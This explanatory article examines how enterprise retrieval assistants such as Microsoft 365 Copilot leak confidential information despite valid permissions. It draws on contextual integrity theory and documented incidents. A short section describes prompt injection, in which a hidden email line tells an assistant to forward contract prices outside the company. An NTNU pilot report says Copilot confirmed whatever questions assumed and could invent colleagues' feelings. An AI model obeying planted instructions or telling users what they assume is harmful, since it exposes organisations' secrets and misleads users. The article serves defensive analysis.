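# Information flow control for AI assistants that search confidential documents

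## What a retrieval assistant can reach, and how its access is decided

A retrieval assistant is an AI assistant that searches stored documents, mail or chats and uses what it finds to answer a question or carry out a task. Organisations run these assistants over their own records, which cover many cases, deals, investigations and plans whose details only a limited group should know. Organisations have traditionally protected those details with permissions, which are stored rules on which people or programs may read or change an item. Information flow control, a broader approach from computer security, also restricts where information may travel after someone has read it. Retrieval assistants have made this approach relevant to ordinary offices, because an assistant can reveal confidential information to the wrong people even when every permission it used was valid.

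Many people already have access to such an assistant. Microsoft (2026) reported on its July 29 earnings call that customers were paying for more than 30 million seats of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its mail, document and chat programs. Each seat is a licence for one person, who may not use it. NHS England is rolling Copilot out to 505,000 clinicians and staff. Access could grow much further, since Microsoft 365 itself had 470 million paid seats in October, roughly sixteen for every Copilot seat reported in July, according to Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*. Microsoft gave no new Copilot user count in October, as Millward noted in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (2026), but it did report that daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter.

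Many companies also build their own agents, programs that use an AI model to act through other software. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) cites Microsoft data showing that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies use agents built with little or no programming.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing manager asks Copilot to write a status update for the company's gearbox supplier. Copilot combines the request with the manager's working context, such as a current meeting or last week's chats on the topic. It then looks for material to base the reply on, a step Microsoft calls grounding. Microsoft says this material can come from the manager's emails, files, chats and meetings, from the web, and from anything the manager attaches.

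To search, the assistant turns the request into queries, which are usually much shorter. In a web search example from an older version of Microsoft's privacy documentation, a user tells Copilot that the company is considering acquiring a firm named Fabrikam and asks for a summary of Fabrikam's public finances and strategy. Copilot sends two queries to the Bing search engine, "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials", so the word "acquisition" does not leave the company.

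Queries over work data go to an index, a catalogue that the software prepares in advance so that searches run quickly. The index that Microsoft describes supports two kinds of search. Keyword search matches the words of the query against the words in documents. Embedding search, which Microsoft calls semantic search, compares meanings. A model converts each piece of text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. The software converts the query in the same way and returns the texts with the nearest vectors. A common measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between the query vector *q* and the text vector *d*:

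cos θ = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. In Microsoft's example, a user wants to find an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work, and the search also matches words such as "elated", "excited" and "amazed". The purchasing manager's search could likewise return an email that doesn't contain the word "gearbox".

Copilot has an organisation-wide index, built from text files in SharePoint (Microsoft's system for shared sites and files), and a personal index for each user that includes the user's own mailbox. The organisation-wide index contains files that some users are not allowed to open, so the software has to filter results by each user's permissions. Administrators cannot turn semantic indexing off, but they can exclude a whole SharePoint site from search.

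The software then ranks the matches. Copilot's ranking depends on the user's activity and close colleagues as well as the text, so two people with identical permissions may get different results for the same question. Many systems also split long documents into chunks and pass on only the best matches. Microsoft describes this method for files uploaded to agents in Copilot Studio, its tool for building custom agents.

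The selected text goes into the model's context, which is all the text the model processes when it writes a reply. For the purchasing manager, the context might hold both an email about delivery dates and an email about a plan to drop the supplier.

The model then produces either an answer or a tool call, a structured instruction for other software to do something such as send an email or create a meeting. Microsoft is extending Copilot toward taking actions through tool calls. Its Cowork feature, which completes multi-step tasks using work data, became generally available in June 2026.

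After replying, Copilot stores the request, the response and citations to the sources in the user's chat history. Any source material in the stored response is a new copy, kept outside the folder whose permissions protected the original. Users can delete the history, and administrators can search it and set how long the company keeps it. Copilot also has a memory feature that carries details about the user from one conversation to the next.

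### Whose permissions the assistant uses

Ordinary software outside the model determines what a search may return by checking an account's permissions, so the results depend heavily on whose account it checks.

Copilot uses the account of the person asking, and Microsoft's architecture documentation describes its access as "always scoped to the signed‑in user's permissions". Permission to view an item is enough for Copilot to retrieve it. Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain* reports that guidance Microsoft updated in August 2026 still sets the same limit. Custom agents can work this way too. The agent receives a token, a digital credential that represents the user, and exchanges it for the right to act as the user. An assistant that uses the user's permissions can retrieve only what the user could already open, but this includes items exposed by oversharing,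 meaning permissions that are valid but wider than anyone intended.

The alternative is a service account, which belongs to a program. *Agent 365 Identity*, which Microsoft wrote while the product was in preview, describes agents with their own identity and permissions, and sometimes their own mailbox and a place in the organisation chart. An administrator assigns the permissions. Microsoft says that no user's delegated permissions apply when an agent runs entirely on its own behalf.

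A service account can have wider access than any one user. For example, an agent that answers questions for both human resources and finance may need to read both departments' files, though few employees are allowed to read either. The permission check applies to the account, so unless the builder also checks the person asking, anyone who can chat with the agent can get answers drawn from anything the account can read.

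Copilot Studio also allows an arrangement between these two, in which the person who builds an agent, its maker, connects it to another service using the maker's own credentials. The agent then runs with a real person's permissions, but they are the maker's, not those of the user asking. Microsoft warns that a user might retrieve information that only the maker's account may see. Makers can do this by default, but administrators can require the asking user's credentials instead. Under that stricter setting, every tool call needs a live, signed-in user, so agents that run on a schedule or in the background fail. An organisation that wants unattended agents therefore has to give them some form of standing access.

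This will probably matter more as the number of agents grows. Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents, had over 50 million registered by late October, according to the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). That figure does not show how many search confidential documents, or how many have their own accounts.

### Lists, roles, labels and loss prevention

An access control list is the list of people or roles allowed to read an item. When someone tries to open a file, or their search finds it, the software looks for their account on the list and grants or refuses access.

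With role-based access control, administrators assign permissions to a role, such as payroll officer or member of a project site, instead of to each person. People gain or lose those permissions when they gain or lose the role. Microsoft uses role-based access control to limit what Copilot's searches return.

A sensitivity label is a mark such as "Confidential" that office software attaches to a file or message. Some labels only add a visible marking. Others also encrypt the file and specify what each user may do with it, and Copilot follows those usage rights. According to Microsoft, items inside a labeled team or site do not inherit its label.

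Data loss prevention (DLP) rules stop software from processing or sending certain content. A rule can be triggered by a sensitivity label or a recognisable pattern, such as a credit card number. DLP can cover gaps that labels leave. In early 2025, for example, a label could stop Copilot from using a file's content but not from finding the file through its metadata, the descriptive information stored with it. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025) identified a new type of DLP policy as a possible solution, and Microsoft made that policy generally available by the end of June. Similar policies can restrict custom agents, according to Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations*.

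### Three questions behind one permission

When people did their own searching, permission to read a file could stand in for several judgements. The reader opened the file, considered what it was for, and chose whom to tell. An assistant can do the finding, the selecting and the writing in one step, so it helps to separate three questions:

1. May this person read the item?
2. May the assistant use the item for this task?
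3. May the result go to this audience?

An access control list specifies who may read a document, but contains nothing about the task or the recipient. The purchasing manager may well be working on the plan to drop the gearbox supplier, in which case he or she may read the emails about it and the permission check passes. But the plan doesn't belong in a status update, and the supplier certainly shouldn't learn of it from one.

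Copilot's users have some control over the second question. A switch called Work IQ determines whether Copilot can draw on work data. It is on by default for people with the relevant licence and applies to all their work data at once, so the manager cannot use it to include the delivery dates but exclude the plan. The manager could also tell Copilot to use a single file, but would need to know already which file is suitable.

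Microsoft has built a check on the third question into Teams, its chat program. Microsoft says that when a user asks Copilot a question in a group chat, everyone sees the answer immediately if every member has access to the sources behind it. If not, the person who asked gets a private preview and can approve or reject it for the group. Microsoft's support guidance says this review is necessary because the answer may include information that some members don't have permission to access. The check takes the audience into account, but the automatic part still relies on permissions. If every member can open a confidential file because it sits on an old company-wide site, an answer that draws on it appears without a preview.

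An outside service can also receive confidential information. In the Fabrikam example, the search engine received two queries that revealed little. But Copilot may base its queries on work data as well as the user's request, so a query could reveal more. According to Microsoft, DLP can block web search when a request includes a type of sensitive information it recognises, such as a passport number. A planned acquisition has no standard format, so an organisation would have to define its own pattern to detect mentions of one.

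### Prompt injection and leakage in good faith

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in content that an assistant reads, and the assistant follows them. For example, an attacker might send an email with a hidden line telling the assistant to look up contract prices and forward them to an outside address. The potential damage depends on what the assistant can reach. This is one reason maker credentials are risky. TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* argues that they widen the effects of a successful attack because the agent acts with its maker's access.

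Leakage in good faith happens when a user makes an honest request and the assistant's result contains confidential information. Because there is no attacker, defences that look for malicious instructions do not help.

Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CI-Work*, a test of AI agents in simulated workplaces, give this situation a formal description. A user has a private data store *D* and asks an agent to retrieve information from it and share some of it with a recipient. If *o*ₜ is the set of entries that the agent retrieves at step *t*, then after *T* steps it has collected

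*E* = *o*₁ ∪ *o*₂ ∪ … ∪ *o*_T.

Fu and colleagues divide *E* into two non-overlapping sets. The essential set contains the entries the task requires. The sensitive set contains the entries whose disclosure to the recipient would violate privacy norms, such as a company's walk-away price in a negotiation. A leak occurs when the agent's final message discloses anything from the sensitive set. Since every entry in *E* comes from the user's own store, a check on the user's permissions would allow them all. The same entry can also be essential for one recipient and sensitive for another, without any change to its access control list.

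## How permitted access turns into a breach of confidence

The purchasing manager's status update would break a confidence if it revealed the plan to drop the gearbox supplier, even though the permission check passes. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the information scholar Helen Nissenbaum, can explain why. It holds that privacy is preserved when information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from.

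*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposed the theory of contextual integrity to explain how surveillance in public places can violate a right to privacy, which several prominent accounts of privacy handled poorly. Nissenbaum's 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*, gave the first comprehensive account of the theory. Bit by Bit's *6.6.3 Privacy* quotes its central claim, that the right to privacy is "a right to appropriate flow of personal information" rather than a right to secrecy or control.

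### What makes a flow appropriate

A flow is any passage of information from one party to another. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes every flow with five parameters:

- the data subject, whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the information type, such as symptoms, grades or salary
- the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes, for example in confidence or with consent

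The subject, sender and recipient are identified by their roles (physician, customer, investor), not simply as individuals. Bit by Bit gives the example that many people would not mind their doctor sharing their health records with another doctor, but would object if the doctor sold the same records to a marketing company. The subject, sender and information type are the same in both cases, but the recipient and transmission principle differ.

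The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five, although privacy law has many examples. Information may pass with notice, because a law requires it, in exchange for money, or on the condition that it goes both ways. A street camera changes the last condition because people walking down the street can usually see who is looking at them, but can't see who is watching through the camera.

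Nissenbaum argues that a description that omits any of the five parameters is ambiguous. She and Kirsten Martin tested this in two large surveys, using short scenarios whose details they varied systematically. All five parameters affected respondents' answers, and the results supported the view that different people read an incomplete description differently.

An information flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. Some of these norms are in statutes or professional codes, while others are unwritten customs, such as not asking colleagues what they earn. They vary between cultures and change over time. Many also serve the purpose of the setting. Medical confidentiality, for example, protects public health as well as patients' feelings, because patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away.

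Law is an imperfect guide to norms. *Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) gives the example of photographing a stranger on a train, which may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. A company's written policy may likewise permit things that its employees would regard as a betrayal.

The theory also explains why "public or private" is too coarse a division. When courts put their paper records online, the recipients changed from people who visited a courthouse to anyone with a browser, and the conditions of access changed too, though some people defended the move on the grounds that the records were already public. Similarly, ten shoppers who each glimpse a person's trolley on different days learn much less than one company that records all ten trips. An office that divides its files into "internal" and "external" has the same problem, since the canteen menu and a list of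 planned redundancies are both internal. Nissenbaum accepts that two categories can be enough in a narrow setting. For instance, a hospital might put records of mental illness under tighter rules than other records.

Offices also hold confidential information that is not personal, such as a plan to drop a supplier. Nissenbaum's theory concerns information about people, but its five parameters still describe these flows well if the company or the matter takes the place of the data subject. The CI-Work test extends the theory in this way when it treats a walk-away price as sensitive. The theory's moral argument is harder to extend, so a company's claim to secrecy has to rest on something else, such as a contract or a duty to shareholders.

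Some flows are too new to have norms. PrivaCI's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* gives three possible results of comparing a flow with the norms: conformance, breach, or a lacuna, where no norm covers the flow. Retrieval assistants probably create many lacunae. For example, few offices have a settled custom on whether software may summarise a year of a colleague's calendar entries.

A flow that breaches an established norm is not necessarily wrong. Nissenbaum presumes in favour of the norm, then weighs the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. She acknowledges the objection that norms often become established because they suit the powerful. That objection matters in workplaces, where management usually decides what is confidential.

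### Norms written as logic

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) expresses part of the theory of contextual integrity in temporal logic, a formal language with operators for time such as "at some earlier point" and "eventually". In the paper's model, people in roles send each other messages, and each message contains attributes of some person. A norm is a formula about such a message.

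Nissenbaum cites a rule from the US medical privacy law, HIPAA, that fits this form. A covered entity, such as a hospital, may disclose psychotherapy notes to the patient only if the patient's psychiatrist has approved this beforehand. Suppose that *p*₁ sends *p*₂ a message containing an attribute of type *t* about person *q*. The rule then becomes:

inrole(*p*₁, covered-entity) ∧ inrole(*p*₂, patient) ∧ (*q* = *p*₂) ∧ (*t* ∈ psychotherapy-notes) → ◆ ∃*p* (inrole(*p*, psychiatrist) ∧ send(*p*, *p*₁, approval))

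The part before the arrow describes the flow. The sender is a covered entity, the recipient is a patient, the information is about that same patient, and it consists of psychotherapy notes. The part after the arrow is the transmission principle. The symbol ◆ means "at some earlier time" and ∃*p* means "there is some person *p*", so a psychiatrist must already have sent the covered entity an approval. (As written, any psychiatrist will do. A complete version would tie *p* to the patient.)

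This is a negative norm, which states that a flow may happen only if a condition holds. A positive norm states that a flow may happen if a condition holds, for example that a hospital may send patients their own health information. DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws*, summarise how the two kinds combine. Writing φ⁺ for positive norms and φ⁻ for negative ones, every message has to satisfy:

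send(*p*₁, *p*₂, *m*) → (φ₁⁺ ∨ φ₂⁺ ∨ …) ∧ (φ₁⁻ ∧ φ₂⁻ ∧ …)

A message must be allowed by at least one positive norm and satisfy every negative norm. So the hospital's general permission to send patients their own records does not override the special rule on psychotherapy notes.

An access control list does not record whom the information is about, who approved the disclosure, or what must happen afterwards. Some norms depend on later events. *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Datta, 2018) cites a US financial privacy rule under which a bank that shares customers' data with an unaffiliated company must notify the customers before or after doing so. A check made when the data is sent cannot establish that the bank will give notice later.

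We can use these parameters to identify what goes wrong when a retrieval assistant breaches a confidence while using valid permissions. This can happen in at least five ways.

### Search without effort

The effort needed to find information on a company's shared drives used to protect it. This protection, called practical obscurity, exists when people could find information but hardly anyone would. If an employee can open 100,000 files and needs one minute to check each, checking them all would take about 1,667 hours, or 42 working weeks. An assistant can search an index of the same files in seconds, and the employee doesn't have to guess what a file is called.

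Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent security company Zenity, told John that business permission systems relied on friction to deter curious people, and that agents do not get frustrated or tired. An employee can also receive confidential information without looking for it. In the comic sketch that prompted John's article, an employee named Brenda asks Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot draws on a restructuring file marked "Don't Share" and tells her that her role ends in February.

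An assistant changes one parameter, the transmission principle. A file on an open site used to reach only colleagues who had a reason to look for it and made the effort, but an assistant delivers it to anyone whose request happens to resemble it.

For a file like Brenda's, one can fairly object that obscurity was only luck and that nobody agreed to it as a condition. Only a small group was supposed to know about the restructuring, but the file was in the wrong place, and the effort of searching hid the mistake. The objection is weaker for records that a company deliberately leaves open for people to consult when they need to, such as old project folders or a register of complaints. Having to go and look for those records was part of the arrangement, as it was with paper court records.

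### Aggregation

Aggregation means learning something confidential by combining items that are each harmless or permitted. Nissenbaum retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest mentions that the first person who confessed to him admitted a murder. Later, a guest at a party greets the priest and mentions having been the first person to confess to him. Anyone who hears both remarks can infer that the guest admitted a murder, which neither remark reveals on its own.

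The information type changes when pieces of information are combined. Two remarks about a priest's career together reveal a fact about a crime, and room bookings and seating plans in an office can together reveal a fact about redundancies.

The following example is constructed, and its numbers illustrate the arithmetic rather than describe a real company. An employee asks an assistant to help plan the team's work for next year. Before the search, the chance that the company plans to cut the team is 5%, so the odds are 1:19. The assistant finds three items that all staff may read:

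- The team's director has a weekly meeting with an employment lawyer.
- The recruitment page no longer lists the team's vacancies.
- A draft seating plan for next year has no desks for the team.

Assume that each clue is four times likelier if the company plans the cut than if it does not. Assume also that the clues are independent given the truth, which means that once we know whether the company plans the cut, learning one clue tells us nothing more about the others. By Bayes' rule, each clue then multiplies the odds by four:

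(1 / 19) × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 / 19

The odds are now 64:19, which is a probability of 64 / (64 + 19), or about 77%. It would have been 17% after one clue and 46% after two. The order of the clues doesn't matter, so no single clue is the confidential one.

Clues in a real office are often dependent. Suppose that the company might be moving the team to another building and advertising its vacancies there. That would explain both the missing vacancies and the missing desks. In general, the factor for the third clue, *C*₃, has to take the first two into account:

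P(*C*₃ | cut, *C*₁, *C*₂) / P(*C*₃ | no cut, *C*₁, *C*₂)

If the desks were certain to disappear once the vacancies did, with or without a cut, this ratio would be 1, and the odds would stay at 16:19, a probability of 46%. If all three clues were one clue in different forms, the probability would be only 17%. Dependence can also raise the probability. When the innocent explanations tend to exclude one another, the three clues rarely appear together unless the company plans a cut. A third ratio of 8 instead of 4 would give odds of 128:19, or 87%.

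An assistant that treats related clues as independent will therefore often be overconfident. It may also miss contrary evidence, such as a newly approved training budget for the team, if the search returned only items that matched the request. Even at 77%, the inference is wrong nearly one time in four, and in those cases an assistant that presents it as fact would start a false rumour rather than reveal a secret.

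*Privacy in Context*, a set of lecture slides (Radics, 2009), describes how the formal model handles inference. Each message adds its contents to what the recipient knows, and computation rules then let the recipient derive further attributes. But such a rule either applies or does not, whereas the three clues only change how probable a cut looks. To use the model here, somebody would have to decide how probable a cut must look before the employee counts as knowing about it.

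Nissenbaum argues that drawing conclusions from lawfully held data can violate people's privacy, which companies often deny. When the retailer Target inferred from purchases which customers were pregnant, in her view the result was subject to the norms for pregnancy, not the looser norms for toiletries and vitamins. She adds that there may be good reason to restrict the original data because of what it can reveal. In an office, such restrictions could prevent ordinary work. For example, the people who arrange the furniture could not do their jobs if seating plans were as secret as redundancy plans.

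### Readers beyond the asker

An answer may go into a channel, a meeting summary or an email that people other than the person who asked will read. This changes the recipient parameter, as in the purchasing manager's update to the supplier.

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the US financial privacy law, contains a rule for a similar situation. A company that receives customer data from a bank may not pass it to another unaffiliated company unless the bank could lawfully have disclosed it to that company directly. When DeYoung and colleagues translated this rule into logic, the term "may send" appeared inside its own definition, because whether the second disclosure is lawful depends on whether a disclosure by the bank would be lawful. Ordinary definitions were not enough, so they added fixed-point operators, which give such circular definitions a precise meaning.

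The idea suits retrieval assistants well. The manager could pass on the contents of an email only to people its author could properly have sent it to. An answer that draws on five emails would have to pass this test for all five. This is demanding, and it assumes that the software can still identify which sources contributed to each sentence.

A simpler approach is to share only what the task requires. *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 2024) studies assistants that fill in forms for a user, and counts any unnecessary information as leakage. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that this replaces contextual integrity with data minimisation, the principle of sharing as little as possible. A necessity test is useful for filtering out careless extras, but it cannot replace a norm about who should know, as the gearbox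 example shows. Repeating the supplier's own address to it is unnecessary but harmless. If the supplier asks whether the company will renew the contract, however, a complete answer requires the plan that the manager must withhold.

Audiences also change after the assistant replies. Someone who joins a project channel in March may be able to read answers the assistant posted there in January, and recipients can forward an email to anyone. A check made when the reply is sent covers only the people who can read it then.

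### Material put to a second purpose

Suppose an employee messages a manager about a course of medical treatment so that the manager can rearrange shifts. Six months later, the manager asks an assistant to draft the employee's annual appraisal, and the draft mentions frequent absences for treatment. The manager still has permission to read the message, but the assistant has used it for an appraisal instead of for scheduling.

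Scholars disagree about which parameter covers purpose. *GoldCoin* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats it as part of the transmission principle. On this view, the employee disclosed the treatment on condition that the manager used the information for scheduling. Anupam Datta, who helped write the 2006 formalisation, has urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth parameter for use. By 2019 Nissenbaum was "increasingly persuaded", partly because a company can obtain data by buying another company even when rules would restrict or prohibit a transfer between them.

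Contextual integrity is about flows of information, and no information passes between people when a manager remembers an old message while writing an appraisal. An assistant makes this later use of the message easier to detect because it retrieves the message again, creating a new event that software can check.

The 2006 logic did not include purpose, and DeYoung and colleagues had to add it to express HIPAA. HIPAA lets a hospital use health information for its own treatment, payment or health care operations. Their logic arranges purposes in a hierarchy, so that administering a blood test counts as a kind of treatment. An office could build a similar hierarchy, with "arranging cover for a shift" under "scheduling" and "annual appraisal" under a different purpose.

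Establishing someone's actual purpose is much harder. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) describes a way to audit it. The auditor works out every course of action that a physician planning only for treatment might take, then compares these with the log. If the logged actions match none of them, the physician had some other purpose. The audit is inconclusive if the logged actions fit a strategy that is among the best both for treating the patient and for making a profit by referring the record to the physician's own practice. Logs may also lack the information an audit needs, as *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) points out.

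Retrieval assistants may make it somewhat easier to tell why someone read a file. A log of opened files would show only that a manager read a message, whereas the request "draft the annual appraisal" would show what the manager was using it for. But requests can be vague, and an assistant that searches broadly may retrieve the message for a reason the manager never had.

### Memory and shared sessions

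An assistant may carry facts from one matter into the next through a memory feature, or because the user continues in the same conversation. For example, a human resources officer spends the morning on a confidential investigation into an employee's expenses, then in the afternoon asks the same assistant to compare candidates for promotion, including that employee. The assistant still has the morning's material in its context and describes the employee as a possible financial risk. The promotion panel was not supposed to know about the investigation, and the allegation may turn out to be false.

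Here too the recipient changes, even though the user is the same person. Contextual integrity defines recipients by role, so an officer acting as an investigator is a different recipient from the same officer sitting on a promotion panel. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to document retrieval in a clinic. In that system, a doctor who makes a request in an administrative capacity cannot use the access that comes with the role of doctor.

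In a shared session, if one colleague asks an agent about a contract and another continues the conversation, the second can receive facts that the agent retrieved with the first colleague's permissions.

Access control lists are of little help because the assistant doesn't open a file the second time. The permission check happened in the morning, when the officer was allowed to see the material. Thornton and colleagues explicitly exclude the repetition of earlier context from the scope of their system, which controls document delivery but not what the model later writes. A remembered fact also has no access control list unless the designers give it one. If the officer leaves the investigation and loses access to its files, the assistant may still have their contents in memory.

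PrivaCI (2026), a symposium report on contextual integrity, lists workplace AI tools among the technologies that create opportunities for data to move across contexts and over time. It describes the problem as increasingly complex but not necessarily new. Human advisers have always carried knowledge from one client to the next, but they can recognise that a fact came from another client and keep quiet about it. An AI assistant's stored memory may no longer include where the fact came from.

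### Would perfect permissions prevent these breaches?

Many real leaks involve oversharing, which means that at least one permission was wrong by the standards of the people who set it. Bargury tells John that agents find and exploit "misconfigurations and over-permissioning". Microsoft publishes a guide to cleaning up oversharing before an organisation deploys Copilot, which would make little sense if the permissions were correct.

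Suppose an organisation has set its permissions perfectly, so that people can read an item if and only if some part of their job requires it.

Most breaches caused by effortless search disappear if the assistant can open only the files its user can open. An employee who cannot read the restructuring file, for example, cannot reach it through the assistant either. Some breaches remain because certain jobs require wide access. A payroll officer needs to be able to open any salary record but should normally open only the one that needs correcting. If the officer asks the assistant for background on a new colleague, the answer may include the colleague's salary. The officer has permission to see the salary, but only for payroll work, and narrower permissions would prevent that work.

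Aggregation remains a problem because staff need room bookings, vacancies and seating plans, which together can reveal confidential information. The organisation could hide one of the three, but it would first have to know that this combination was dangerous, and the number of combinations grows quickly: twenty items can form 1,140 groups of three. Access lists only restrict individual items, and an employee may already have heard one of the clues in conversation.

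A correct access list also does not prevent breaches in which information reaches a wider audience. For example, a purchasing manager must be able to read a plan to work on it, but a message the assistant writes for the manager may disclose the plan to a supplier who is not on the list. The software checked the list for the manager but not for the supplier. Checking the recipients against the list before sending would catch this case. It would miss a case in which everyone in a channel may read a file for their own work but should not discuss it there.

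Perfect permissions also don't stop the message about medical treatment from being used for a second purpose, because the manager needed access to it to arrange the shifts. An organisation could try to use permissions to enforce purposes by giving people a separate account for each role. The human resources officer would have one account for investigations and another for promotions, each with its own files and memory. This would prevent the leak between the two matters if the officer always used the right account. Separate accounts are practical for a few sensitive roles, but not for a manager who moves between scheduling and appraisals several times a day. Without them, perfect permissions also don't prevent leaks through memory, because the assistant repeats the fact without checking any file's permissions.

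These could all be called permission errors if "permission" meant a rule that specified the purpose, the audience and everything the reader already knows. Such a rule would resemble the norms in the 2006 logic much more than the access control lists that organisations have now.

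## Documented incidents and where each flow went wrong

An attack, a software bug, or a mistaken permission change contributed to most published incidents. Of the nine cases in this section, six are attacks that security researchers demonstrated, one is a software bug, and one is a mistaken change that gave staff access to data they were not supposed to see. In the remaining case, the assistant breached a confidence while its software worked as designed, with no attack or mistaken permission change.

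### The Australian government trial

On 16 November 2023, the Australian government announced a six-month trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot across its public service, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A*. The agency led the trial, and its *Whole-of-government adoption of generative AI* reports that some participants used Copilot to reach documents "that they should not have had permission to access". Participants also said Copilot brought up sensitive data that staff had not classified or stored properly.

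A representative of one government agency blamed the leaks on poor information management in SharePoint and called this a governance issue, "not a Copilot issue". The evaluators largely agreed, attributing the leaks mainly to organisations that had not checked how securely they stored information before adopting Copilot.

The permissions were valid, so this is oversharing combined with effortless search. Participants in the evaluation reported such leaks from their own work, which is good evidence that they happen. The evaluation does not count the leaks or describe the documents, so it is weak evidence about how much harm they do.

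At least one agency classified its documents with Janusseal, another company's product, whose labels did not work with Copilot. Interviewees thought this could expose information to staff who had no permission to see it. Microsoft replied that this was a third-party labelling issue rather than a security issue, and that Copilot had a built-in fail-safe. If some of the reported leaks involved labels that Copilot could not read, wide permissions were not the only cause of those leaks.

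In a stricter kind of pure case, the permissions would be correct as well as valid, like those of the manager who needs to read a message about medical treatment to arrange shifts. None of the nine cases clearly fits that description. A Norwegian pilot of Microsoft 365 Copilot came closer, although its findings concern risks more than events. *Pilotere Copilot for Microsoft 365* (Skipenes, Blichfeldt and colleagues, 2024) reports on tests at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), which has more than 70,000 users.

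In one of their examples, a person applies for two jobs at the university. Administrative rules treat the applications as separate cases, and the assessment in one must not influence the other. Someone who works on both may need to read both files, so permissions cannot keep the assessments apart when that person asks Copilot for help.

In another example, a user could ask Copilot what mood a named colleague was in and get an answer. Skipenes and colleagues argued that Copilot created a new risk, because it could do in seconds what might take a person many hours of reading. During the project, people had repeatedly told the university's team that there was no new risk, because Copilot used only what its user could already open. Copilot's answer about a colleague's mood could also be wrong. The team observed that Copilot tended to confirm whatever the question assumed, and thought Copilot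 would probably invent feelings when it had too little material.

Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, worked with the university on the project. In its *Skriftlig innspill til Malthe Sorenssen utvalget*, a submission to a government committee, Datatilsynet says that Copilot would make weaknesses such as poor access control visible and greatly amplify them. According to NTNU's *Copilot* page, from 19 March 2026 employees could no longer use Copilot Chat in Outlook, in the mobile app or on the web, because the university wanted time to reassess privacy and security as Microsoft expanded the feature. They could still use it in Teams.

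### Labelled mail in Copilot Chat

In January and February 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled "Confidential" from users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders, even though their organisations had set DLP rules to prevent this. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes advisory CW1226324 of 3 February, in which Microsoft attributed the problem to a "code issue". Other folders did not appear to be affected. Microsoft was distributing a fix by 10 February and expected to finish by 24 February.

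The Office365ITPros author tested the rule after the fix arrived, using a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot answered that it could find an internal reference to the project but could not disclose the content. The author added that Sent Items is an easy folder to test because confidential messages routinely end up there.

Microsoft told ITPro that the bug gave nobody "access to information they weren't already authorized to see" (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). The users had written the emails themselves. Microsoft accepted that Copilot should have excluded them, but said its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact". The access controls did remain intact, but the DLP policies were intact only in the sense that they were still switched on, since the software did not apply them to these two folders.

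TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026) calls Microsoft's response technically true but beside the point, because the organisations had decided that the AI should not process this mail at all. Microsoft's response addresses whether the person may read the item, but not whether the assistant may use it. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, likewise describes the bug as a failure of policy enforcement.

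The objection matters in practice because Copilot could copy the lowest settlement a client would accept from a lawyer's unsent draft into a letter to the other side. Microsoft's statement covers what users could see but not what they did with the summaries.

A label can also encrypt a message and deny readers the right to copy text from it, which stops Copilot from summarising it for them. But whoever applies the encryption always keeps that right, according to Microsoft's documentation, so Copilot can return content that a user encrypted personally. Ordinary label encryption was therefore a weak backup to the DLP rule for users' own mail, because it would not have stopped Copilot from summarising messages that they had written and encrypted themselves.

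The scale of the incident is unclear. TechRepublic reported that Britain's National Health Service had flagged the bug internally, and that Microsoft had not said how many organisations it affected. TechInformed reported that public copies of the incident record also omit when the bug first appeared and how many emails Copilot processed.

Even without a bug, a label could block Copilot from using a file's content in some apps but not others. One label setting prevents Office programs from sending a file's content to certain online services, including Copilot. Practical 365's *Blocking Access to File Content in Different Ways* quotes Microsoft documentation saying that files with this setting remained available to Copilot "for other scenarios", such as Teams and chat in a browser. The article confirms that the browser chat could find documents that had seemed to be blocked.

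Microsoft has since narrowed these gaps. In May 2026 it announced that the setting would cover more platforms and all connected services that analyse content in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, according to Office365ITPros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026). Microsoft also extended the DLP rules to labelled Office files in any storage location from mid-April, as described in its notice *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026).

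An organisation that relies on labels can also have a leak while all its software works as documented. Microsoft says that Copilot does not recognise the labels that protect Teams meetings and chats. A label on a calendar invitation covers its text but not the date, time or recipients. If a director labels a weekly meeting with an employment lawyer as confidential, Copilot can still treat the fact that they meet as unlabelled.

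### Meta's internal exposure

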